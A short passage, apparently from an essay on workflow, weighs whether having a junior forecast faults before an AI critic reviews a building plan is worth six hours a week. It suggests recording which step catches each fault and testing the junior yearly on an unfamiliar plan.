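The extra work takes six hours, or just under 4 per cent of the office's 160-hour week. The AI critic might have found the flood risk by itself, so the office can't be sure that the forecasts were worth the time. The office could record which step first caught each fault, and after 20 projects drop any step that had caught nothing new.

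One of the main reasons for sketching first is to make the junior a better judge. The record would not show whether that was happening, so the office would still have to test the junior every year on an unfamiliar plan with known faults.
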